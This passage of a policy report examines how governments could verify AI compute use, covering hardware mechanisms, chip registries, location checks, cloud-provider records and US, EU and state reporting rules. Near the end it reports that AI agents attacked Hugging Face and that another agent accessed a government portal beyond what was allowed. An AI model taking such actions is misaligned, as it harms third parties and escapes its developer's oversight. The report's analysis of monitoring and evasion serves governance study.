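Hardware made for governance remains a proposal. The best-known design, FlexHEG, would put an extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator. The processor would count operations, record hashes of the training data and support proofs that certain operations did not take place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that a version built on existing secure hardware is feasible soon, but that one that could withstand a determined state still needs research. It found no prototype of a related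 idea, in which a training run could start only with cryptographic approval from several parties. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years, and the hardware already in data centres would still lack them.

### Recording the network traffic

Cankaya's design for MIRI does not need a chip that both sides trust. He notes that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that nuclear rivals could both trust, and failed with anything more complex than very simple circuits. His system is for existing data centres, and most of its parts are already on sale.

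The verifier draws a boundary around a group of accelerators, perhaps a few hundred for inference, and puts network taps on the cables that cross it. Each tap copies all the traffic on its cable, hashes it, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic and a log of what each part of it was. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of the tap's output, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The splitter is only fused glass, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope.

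Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching traffic into an isolated room inside its own data centre. The room holds at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each group checks the traffic against the hashes and re-runs the job. An ordinary accelerator that nobody trusts can do the heavy arithmetic, because it receives the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, and so cannot simply return that answer. Other software checks whether the job was training or inference, whether the model was on an approved list and whether its use was permitted. A result leaves the room only if all the computers agree on it.

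The operator might send information past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it more practical to limit such leaks to less than a kilobit per second than to stop them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format would take about 35 years. But the same leak could carry 125 characters of text a second, enough to send out the answers of a model used in secret. The limit therefore protects better against the theft of a newly trained model than against hidden inference.

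Several parts of the system exist separately:

| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying network traffic | Commercial taps in use at stock exchanges and in telecommunications |
| Hashing by devices that check each other | Published design, not yet validated in engineering tests |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | University prototype on a programmable switch; no tamper-resistant version |
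| Exact re-running | Shown for inference with a four-billion-parameter model |
| Isolated evaluation room | Comparable systems for inspecting nuclear warheads; design only for AI |
| Blocking radio and power-line leaks | Known techniques, but no product suited to rapid mass production |
| Complete system | Not built |

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. No one has tested in a trial whether equipment can meet these requirements. The cost depends partly on how much traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, which he lists as an open question.

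A check can fail even when nobody cheated. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, a logged setting can be wrong, and software that judges whether a use was permitted will make mistakes. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of investigations, each requiring more disclosure than the last, to determine whether error or malice caused the failure. He does not work out the procedure for doing this.

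The design is also further along for inference than for training. The chips that serve a model can fit inside a small boundary, and mainly text and files cross it. In a large training run, the chips exchange gradients across the whole cluster, so the verifier would have to draw the boundary around the cluster or tap its internal links. Those links carry far more data, and the verifier would probably record only random samples of it. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, was still testing whether taps can reliably copy the signals on such fast links.

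## Finding the hardware

Every check on an AI workload starts from a list of machines, so the verifier must first find the accelerators. The difficulty of finding them depends mostly on how many are in one place.

### Large sites

A large AI data centre is difficult to hide because it uses so much electricity. The builder needs a high-voltage grid connection or its own power plant and, in most countries, permits. The cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. No state could build a 5-gigawatt campus in secret. The United Arab Emirates plans one of that size with the United States, according to Combs in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*.

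A satellite image doesn't show the chips in a building, so an analyst has to estimate their number from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which this equipment has to remove. The analyst can count the cooling units and look up how much heat each can remove to estimate the most power the building could use. Dividing that by the power per chip gives an estimate of the number of chips.

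Each step in estimating the number of chips from the cooling units adds error. Operators install spare cooling units, and a new building may stand half empty for months, so the count of units tends to overstate the power in use. The power per chip also varies with the chip model and the efficiency of the building. An analyst who correctly estimates 300 megawatts might know only that each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws between 1.2 and 2 kilowatts. The site could then hold from 150,000 to 250,000 chips. Permits and grid applications can narrow the range, because they often state the planned power.

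*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds infrared imaging to these methods, which can detect the heat from an undeclared data centre at a distance. The paper rates coarse detection from power use as possible today, but a facility running climate simulations or financial models can use just as much power. Satellite and power data therefore give a verifier a list of sites to ask about or inspect.

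A government can find sites in its own territory much more easily than a foreign state can, because it can require utilities to report every large customer. A foreign state has to rely on images, trade data and intelligence, and the government it is watching may control the utilities and the permit records.

### How small a site can go unnoticed

If a site with 200,000 chips draws about 300 megawatts, each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts. At that rate, 1,000 chips draw 1.5 megawatts, about as much as a hospital or a small factory. They would fit in an ordinary commercial building, and neither their electricity use nor their heat would stand out.

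The table shows what sites of different sizes could do, assuming H100s at half their peak speed in a 16-bit format.

| Chips at one site | Power | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 7.6 months | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 200,000 | 300 MW | 28 hours | 116 days |

Searching for large sites works well for detecting the largest training runs. Finishing 10²⁷ operations within a year takes more than 60,000 of these chips, which draw nearly 100 megawatts. But a site that draws too little power to attract attention could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in less than eight months. If an operator can spread one training run over many such sites, the search becomes less reliable even for the largest runs in the table.

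Older models needed even less power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, a large open language model from 2022. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, a tenth of what the 1,000-chip site draws.

### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Small sites are hard to find by looking for buildings, so many proposals would track the chips instead. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities made chips at the 14-nanometre level or below, which includes all advanced accelerators. A registry could record each chip's serial number when the chip leaves the factory, and then every sale, move and repair until the chip is destroyed. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium.

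Serial numbers can be copied or filed off. One possible remedy is a physical unclonable function, which uses tiny accidental differences between chips as a fingerprint. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that this technique still needs research, but considers a chip registry feasible in the near term. Analysts can already search customs data for suspicious routes, such as large shipments of processors through a country with few data centres.

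US law gives companies some reason to keep good records after a sale. According to a legal advisory published by Mondaq, a data-centre operator abroad breaks US export rules if it knowingly buys GPUs that someone has already exported without a required licence. Companies that only house tenants' servers can also be liable, so the advisory recommends that they find out which GPUs are in the building, who owns them and who uses them. However, these records stay with the companies and do not form a registry.

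A registry also has to be very nearly complete. Suppose a government registers a million H100s and can account for 99% of them. The missing 1% is 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁵ operations in 23 days if one operator has them all. Some of the missing chips will have failed and been scrapped, and an operator could falsely claim the same of working chips, so the registry would need proof of destruction. It would also have to include chips sold before it existed.

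### Chips that have already gone missing

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips escape the present system. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and its prosecutors have brought several cases over diverted Nvidia hardware. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee to Nvidia lists allegations of:

- exports and attempted exports of H100 and H200 chips worth $160 million;
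- diverted servers worth $510 million;
- a scheme to send millions of dollars' worth of GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

The first case involves about 5,300 GPUs, assuming a price of $30,000 per chip. The second involves nearly 13,000, assuming $40,000 per GPU, including the rest of the server. If one buyer had received all 5,300 GPUs, and they were H100s running at half speed, 10²⁵ operations would have taken about six weeks. Those 5,300 GPUs would draw about 8 megawatts, which is unlikely to attract attention.

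These are allegations, and some of the exports in the first case were only attempts. Smuggled chips may also end up with many small buyers who never combine them. On the other hand, the cases include only schemes that investigators discovered. Estimating the total from them would require knowing what share of smuggling investigators catch, which can't be learned from the cases alone.

Nvidia's own checks suggest that sellers have not always known much about their buyers. According to *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Financial Times, the company sent inspectors to customers in Asia and cut its list of authorized buyers by more than half. A company can fail such a check without having smuggled anything, so the cut does not measure smuggling. But it does show that a sales record proves little when the buyer may be a shell company.

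### How a delay limits distance

A chip can help to prove where it is, because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back. The landmark measures the time between sending and receiving, which gives a maximum distance:

d ≤ c × (t − p) / 2

- d is the distance from the landmark to the chip.
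- c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond.
- t is the measured time.
- p is the shortest time in which the chip could produce its signature.

The time is divided by two because the signal travels both ways. If the reply takes 12 milliseconds and signing takes at least 2, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, could not reply in under 30 milliseconds however good its connection.

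An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer. Each reply time therefore sets a maximum distance from one landmark, which gives a circle around it, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. The true position is usually well inside this area, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre and cables rarely run straight. The verifier still has to calculate with the full speed of light, since an operator might use a faster radio link.

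Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer from a computer near the landmark while the chip was in another country. If the key stays secret, the method is harder to fool than GPS, whose signals an operator can imitate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmarks would be enough, and that setting up and running the system for several years would cost less than a million dollars. The H100 already has the secure component the system needs.

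Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the method's precision at about 20 miles at best. Light covers 20 miles and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so even that precision allows very little unexplained delay. The method can usually identify the country a chip is in but not the building, and near a border it may fail to identify the country.

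A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The landmark then gets no reply, just as it would if the chip had broken or its owner had turned it off for repairs. A location check therefore needs a registry of the chips that should reply and a rule for what happens when one doesn't.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest system in use for identifying and locating chips belongs to their manufacturer, Nvidia. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (specialist cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. At the time, the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, only half the number at the 300-megawatt site in the earlier calculation. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News, and disclosed no penalties for companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting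 US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

Nvidia built the software to help customers maintain their machines. An earlier Nvidia post described it as optional and stressed that Nvidia's GPUs contain no tracking hardware. A program on each host computer collects readings and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can view them and produce reports. In its technical description, Nvidia lists several kinds of data:

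- power, temperature and how busy the chips are;
- memory bandwidth and the condition of the links between chips;
- errors, and the versions of drivers and firmware;
- attestation that a GPU is genuine and its firmware unaltered, which the service checks daily or on demand.

Attestation is available only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The $160 million case involved H100s and H200s, which belong to the older Hopper generation. The software can monitor these types of chip but cannot use attestation to prove their identity.

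The evidence for location is harder to judge. Nvidia's technical description does not mention landmarks or signal delays. It says the tool groups machines by the physical or cloud location under which the customer enrolled them, and a customer could enrol them under the wrong one. The November announcement says customers can use the tool to verify identity and location during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. It does not say how the tool measures location. Nvidia also visits customers after delivery to check that the chips are still where they should be. These visits may be better evidence, but only until someone moves the chips.

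A GPU's identity and location don't show what it is running. It can be genuine and in the right building while it trains a forbidden model, or while a customer in a restricted country uses it over the internet. Separate US rules address remote access. But Nvidia receives several of the same readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training. If the software takes these readings often enough, Nvidia may already have the data to classify workloads on many chips. Nvidia does not propose this use in any of the three statements, and a customer who controls the host computer could forge the readings.

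### G42's assurance framework

In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorized G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). Even at 1.5 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would draw more than 50 megawatts. The US government knows where such chips are supposed to go and is mainly concerned with who will use them.

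In February 2026, G42 announced its "intent to develop" a framework with two parts. The first, a "common operating picture", would show where the US chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. For the second, G42 plans to record how heavily its clusters are used and to track individual tokens cryptographically, which it says will give more assurance about the origin and authorized use of workloads. Combs reports that Jacob Helberg, a US under-secretary of state, told Congress the system could give American policymakers "total transparency". Helberg called it a voluntary pilot.

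The system's progress is less clear. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that the US State Department, in a statement on a late-March meeting, wrote that G42 and its American partners "are exploring" the common operating picture. In the same statement, the department described G42's secure computing environment, which controls and logs access to the chips, as already operational. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* makes a much stronger claim, that the common operating picture is a pilot that tracks every token and workload, but the UAE government has an interest in further chip exports.

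If G42 builds the token tracking, US officials might learn something about workloads. An auditor who knew the size of a model, the number of tokens and how much the chips were used could apply the 2ND rule to check whether inference explains all the work. The announcement does not say whether auditors would learn the size of the models, or how they could confirm that the token records are complete.

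### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Congress may soon make some form of chip tracking compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House on 15 May 2025, a week after the Senate version. The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to set standards for "chip security mechanisms". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page.

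The bill leaves open how much anyone would learn about a chip's location. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, gave three examples of acceptable mechanisms: periodic audits at the buyer's site, certification by a US company that keeps control of the chips, and location checks with landmark servers. CBO (2026), the office that estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the mechanisms to be audits, legal attestations or location trackers. It estimated that the additional work for BIS would require ten full-time employees and $12 million over 2026–2031. That would be enough to process licences and write reports, but hardly enough to inspect hundreds of thousands of chips.

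In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company that knows the date could move chips in or out beforehand. She says she has no legal training, but the objection holds for any inspection scheme. She also criticises the deadline in the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require the mechanisms.

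The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last committee leader whose consent was needed agreed in early December 2026 to keep it in the final version. The Act could not become law until Congress published and passed the defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

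The requirement in the committee's text applies to chips exported or moved within a foreign country, and is meant to show whether they have reached a forbidden destination. It would not help find chips that never leave the United States or chips that China makes for itself. Verifying an agreement between the two countries would require a separate way to count both kinds.

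## What cloud providers and developers see, and what the law makes them report

A list of chips and their locations doesn't show what the chips are doing. The companies that run them know much more about that than any outsider, and laws on AI development mostly rely on what those companies report. A developer without its own data centre has to rent chips from a cloud provider, which keeps records of the rental for its own purposes.

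*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes these records, based on the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviews with six providers. Providers collect the data to bill customers, maintain machines, catch fraud and sell further services.

| Kind of record | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
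| Billing | Type of chip, number hired, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine | How busy the processors and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers do not normally look |

Providers deliberately avoid looking at the content of a customer's computation. Their terms of service let them open a customer's data only with permission, to keep the cluster working, or when the law compels them. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) points out that some providers also design services so that they are technically unable to look. A provider knows where a computation runs, can estimate its size and can often infer its class, but normally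 knows nothing about its content.

The interviews took place between October 2023 and February 2024, and some practices may have changed since. The billing records must still exist, because providers need them to charge for their chips.

### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues want governments to use cloud providers as intermediaries, as they already use banks to look for money laundering and airlines to check passengers. They propose four roles:

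1. **Security.** The provider protects its buildings, its networks and its customers' model weights from thieves.
2. **Record keeping.** The provider keeps data on who used how much computation and gives it to the authorities when the law requires.
3. **Verification.** The provider checks who its customers are and whether their work matches what they declared.
4. **Enforcement.** The provider restricts or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

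Providers already keep the records, can close any account, and are secure enough to stop most opportunistic thieves, though almost certainly not state hackers. Verifying how customers use computation would be the largest change. Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably identify large customers, recognise large-scale training and inference, and estimate the computation used. But to check which data a customer trained on, a provider would have to see the data or use hardware that can confirm which data was used. The same problem limits enforcement, because a provider can shut out a customer but cannot block a particular model without looking at what the customer runs.

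For verification, they suggest that the provider ask every customer with a large enough cluster to declare what it will do with it. The provider would then run an automatic classifier on the job and investigate when the result is unclear. They warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator, so the investigation is essential to the proposal.

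Heim and Egan list signs that would help a provider recognise a large training run:

- The customer wants tens of thousands of chips joined by fast links. A customer that only serves a model can spread its copies over many smaller groups of chips.
- The chips exchange a lot of data with each other and little with the outside world. A service for the public sends a steady stream of replies to many internet addresses.
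- The load doesn't follow the working day. Demand for a public service usually drops at night.

Ordinary business also gives providers clues about large training runs. In late 2023, a customer that wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider, and fewer than a dozen organisations trained models at the largest scale. Heim and Egan conclude that a provider would probably notice any training run above 10²⁶ operations. This is plausible if the customer rents everything from one provider and hides nothing, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates. If a customer divided the work between several providers, none of them would see the whole run.

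### Developers that are their own provider

Many of the largest developers do not rent computing power from an independent company. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced research took place at the biggest cloud companies or in close partnership with them, and that Meta, for example, supplies computing power mainly to itself. Such developers have no independent provider that could contradict a false report.

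Under one proposal, the law would treat a company's internal supply of computing power like any other, so that a developer couldn't escape a duty by claiming not to be a customer. The company would have to keep records, but there would still be no independent party observing the computation. Partnerships raise a milder version of the same problem, because a provider that has invested heavily in a developer loses money if it reports or cuts off that developer.

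Data centres that only house tenants' servers may not know which GPUs are in the building, since Mondaq's advisory notes that many may have assumed US export controls did not concern them.

### Estimating a run from the bill

A provider can estimate the size of a training run with the same hardware calculation that the European Commission allows developers to use:

C = n × t × p × u

Here C is the number of operations, n the number of chips, t the time in seconds, p the peak speed of one chip and u the utilisation.

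Heim and Egan give the example of a customer that hires 48,000 H100s for 60 days and achieves 40% utilisation. Sixty days are about 5.18 million seconds, and an H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The total is:

48,000 × (5.18 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 9.8 × 10²⁵

That is just under 10²⁶, the threshold in several American rules. At $5 per chip per hour, the customer would pay almost $350 million.

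The provider knows the number of chips and the hours almost exactly from the bill, but has to estimate the utilisation. It also may not know the number format, and an H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The table shows how much this matters for the same 48,000 chips and 60 days.

| Utilisation | Operations, 16-bit | Operations, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
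| 40% | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

The formula multiplies its terms, so if the estimate of utilisation is a quarter too low, the total is too. With 16-bit numbers, the run passes 10²⁶ at a utilisation of about 41%. The bill alone doesn't show which side of that legal threshold a customer is on, and a small change in software efficiency could move the customer across it.

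If all the work went into one model, the same bill is almost conclusive evidence that the run passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, because it would do so at a utilisation of little more than 4%. But a bill only shows what Heim and colleagues call a compute budget, which the customer might have spent on training ten smaller models or on serving an existing one.

The provider could measure utilisation instead of guessing it, but it would need to measure how much of the chip's arithmetic capacity is in use. A common reading on Nvidia chips gives the share of time the chip was running any program. A chip can score 100% on that reading while it waits for data and performs only 40% of the arithmetic it is capable of. A provider that mistook that score for the share of arithmetic capacity in use would overestimate the run's computation by a factor of 2.5.

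Heim and Egan recommend that providers trigger warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the provider in the example assumed 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers, the warnings would come after about 30 and 49 days. If the customer's utilisation was in fact 50%, it would cross the threshold on the same day as the second warning. A cautious provider would have to assume high utilisation, and would then get more warnings about customers that never reach the threshold.

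### Who informs the authorities

The main rules that refer to amounts of computation differ in their thresholds and in who has to report.

| Rule | What brings it into effect | Who supplies the information |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Training above 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second | The developer, or the cluster's owner |
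| Proposed US customer-identity rule (January 2024) | A foreign customer of a US cloud provider; a further report if it trains a large model | The cloud provider |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Training above 10²⁶ operations | The developer |
| US rule on remote access to chips (November 2026) | A data centre that gives a restricted customer the capacity of more than about 750 H100s | Chip sellers and data centres |

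Under all six rules, the authority learns about the computation from a company that took part in it or profits from it. Officials can ask for records and punish lies, but none of the rules has them measure the workload themselves.

### Executive Order 14110 and the customer-identity rule

President Biden's October 2023 order required US developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones. Developers also had to report how they protected their models' weights and what their safety tests found. Heim and colleagues note that the order did not address how to verify these reports.

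Owners of clusters with fast network links and a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' locations. The 48,000 H100s in Heim and Egan's example reach less than half that speed on 16-bit numbers, although they can complete a run of about 10²⁶ operations in two months. The owner might therefore not have reported the cluster to the government, even though the government was entitled to a report on the training.

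The order would have added a second source of information about foreign customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify all their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model that could help in cyberattacks. The government could then have checked a foreign developer's statements against the provider's report. It had no such check on American developers, which reported only on themselves. Heim and colleagues suggested extending the provider's duty to domestic customers, but only to the few that use the most computation. Critics had argued that the wider duty to identify every foreign customer would threaten privacy, make American providers less competitive, and be ineffective against cyber threats.

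President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the proposed rule had become final. The reporting system therefore ended before anyone could learn whether it would have caught a developer that failed to report.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. All of these developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

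The threshold decides which companies have duties under the law, but they do not have to report how much computation they used. Each developer works out for itself whether it is above the threshold. If one that is above it does not comply, the state could find out from an employee, since the law protects those who report dangers, or from the abilities of a model the developer releases. Neither source is likely to settle whether a run used 9 × 10²⁵ operations or 1.1 × 10²⁶.

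New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and also relies on developers to come forward. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. In both states, the period starts only once the developer knows about the incident.

### The EU's new powers

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. Developers must also keep technical documentation that states how much computation training used, and the Commission can demand to see it. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. But it would need some grounds for suspicion, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

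Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their availability, and imposing fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Evaluation comes closest to direct observation, because officials can examine the model itself. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements alone, according to a report by the German outlet Heise, relayed in etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These tests can show that a finished model is more capable than its developer admitted, which might justify an investigation. But they can't show how many operations were used to train it, and they come too late to reveal training that is still under way.

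The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes two sets of questions, neither about the amount of computation. The first covered safety, security, outside evaluations, and how developers monitor their models after release. In the second, the Commission asked developers that had published no summary of their training data to provide one and to explain how they respect copyright.

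The number of companies that received each set of questions is unclear. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received the questions on copyright, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives more than 30 as the total for both sets. The Commission did not name the companies. *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), from the Arabic news site عرب 48, reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October and that the requests do not establish any violation.

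The Commission's first use of its new powers does not show whether it could find a developer that hides a large training run. It sent the copyright requests to companies that had failed to publish a document, which anyone could see. The safety requests followed incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic or their victims had already made public. A developer that passed 10²⁵ operations and told nobody would leave no such public sign.

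Heim and colleagues mention a separate EU directive under which data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report their energy consumption, installed power, and incoming and outgoing data traffic. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 500 kilowatts would supply only a few hundred accelerators, so the directive covers sites too small to stand out in satellite images. However, operators measure and report these figures themselves, for environmental purposes. An annual energy total also averages out the variation in power use that distinguishes training from other work. At best, the total would show that a declared amount of computation is implausibly large or small for the site.

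### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, US export controls focused on where chips were sent. A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could still rent one in a third country and use it over the internet. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) introduced a rule to close this gap.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will give significant computing power to a restricted customer. A restricted customer is a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a data centre already has the chips and then takes on such a customer, that change of use also needs a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote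 Access* (2026).

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800, so the limit is a little above 750 chips. TechCrunch arrived at the same figure, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half their peak speed, 750 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, so customers can exceed the limit with far too few chips to train a model at the 10²⁶ level in that time.

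This threshold avoids the main difficulty in the earlier calculation because it counts the capacity a customer can use, not the operations the customer performed. Nobody has to estimate utilisation or, in most cases, distinguish training from inference, since the threshold applies to both. A data centre can apply it using billing records, as long as it knows who the customer really is.

The rule therefore tries to check who the customers are. Sellers must find out whether a data centre's customers belong directly or indirectly to restricted companies, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects sellers to keep records of the data centre's own checks. If the data centre refuses to provide the information, the seller must treat the refusal as a warning sign. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI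 Chips* (2026) goes further, saying that the law then presumes the seller knows of a forbidden use. This gives the seller a reason to ask, which is better than a rule under which sellers benefit from not knowing. Still, BIS sees the records only if it requests them, and a restricted company can hide behind a chain of owners.

Two parts of the rule depend on what the chips are running. The first is an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that shops and social networks show to their users. Companies train and run these systems on the same accelerators as language models, so a data centre that looks only at chips and hours can't tell whether a customer claiming the exemption qualifies. Network traffic may give some indication, but the rule's drafters appear to rely on declarations and on the data centre's inquiries.

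The other is that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies, as Katten explains. A data centre in Malaysia might rent 1,000 GPUs to a local firm that has no Chinese owners but trains a model for a Chinese client. Neither the bill nor the ownership records would show that client. The data centre would have to learn about the firm's own contracts, which are harder to obtain than any reading from a chip.

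The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt, but Katten notes that they must report every month. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. An authority with both figures could compare them and question a site that declares 1,000 GPUs but uses 15 megawatts, enough for about 10,000.

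It is too early to know how well the rule works, because it took effect on 19 November 2026 and data centres that already served restricted customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. If a court agreed with BIS's earlier view, both the licence requirement and the duty to find out who uses the chips could disappear.

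Sellers still have a strong reason to comply with export rules. According to Mondaq's advisory for data-centre operators, civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For an illegal sale of 750 H100s at $30,000 each, the maximum would be $45 million.

### What developers learn about their own systems

A developer can see what a cloud provider cannot, because it has the code, the data, the weights and the records of what its models did. Yet in 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was slow to discover the actions of some of its own agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

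From 11 to 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI attributed the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. In August, OpenAI learned that another of its agents had accessed an Australian government portal in June.

Both cases became known because something went wrong, so they don't show how long OpenAI usually takes to discover an incident. They also don't prove that the information was missing, since the company may have had adequate records that nobody had examined. But a regulator that relies on developers' reports can't learn of an incident before the developer does, and a reporting deadline of 72 hours or 15 days starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

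The July attack also shows how little the class of a workload can reveal. OpenAI was testing finished models, so a perfect classifier would have correctly labelled the work as inference. A model that looks for weaknesses in a practice system and one that breaks into another company's servers can run on the same chips and produce the same kinds of power and network readings inside the cluster. To tell them apart, someone has to look at what the model writes and which outside systems it contacts. A cloud provider might see some of those connections, but providers have promised their customers not to inspect the contents.

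## How changes in AI training affect what can be seen

Developers now rely heavily on inference to build models as well as to run them. This is a problem for most monitoring methods and laws, which are based on the assumption that dangerous development looks like one large training run, in which thousands of chips repeat the same step together for weeks.

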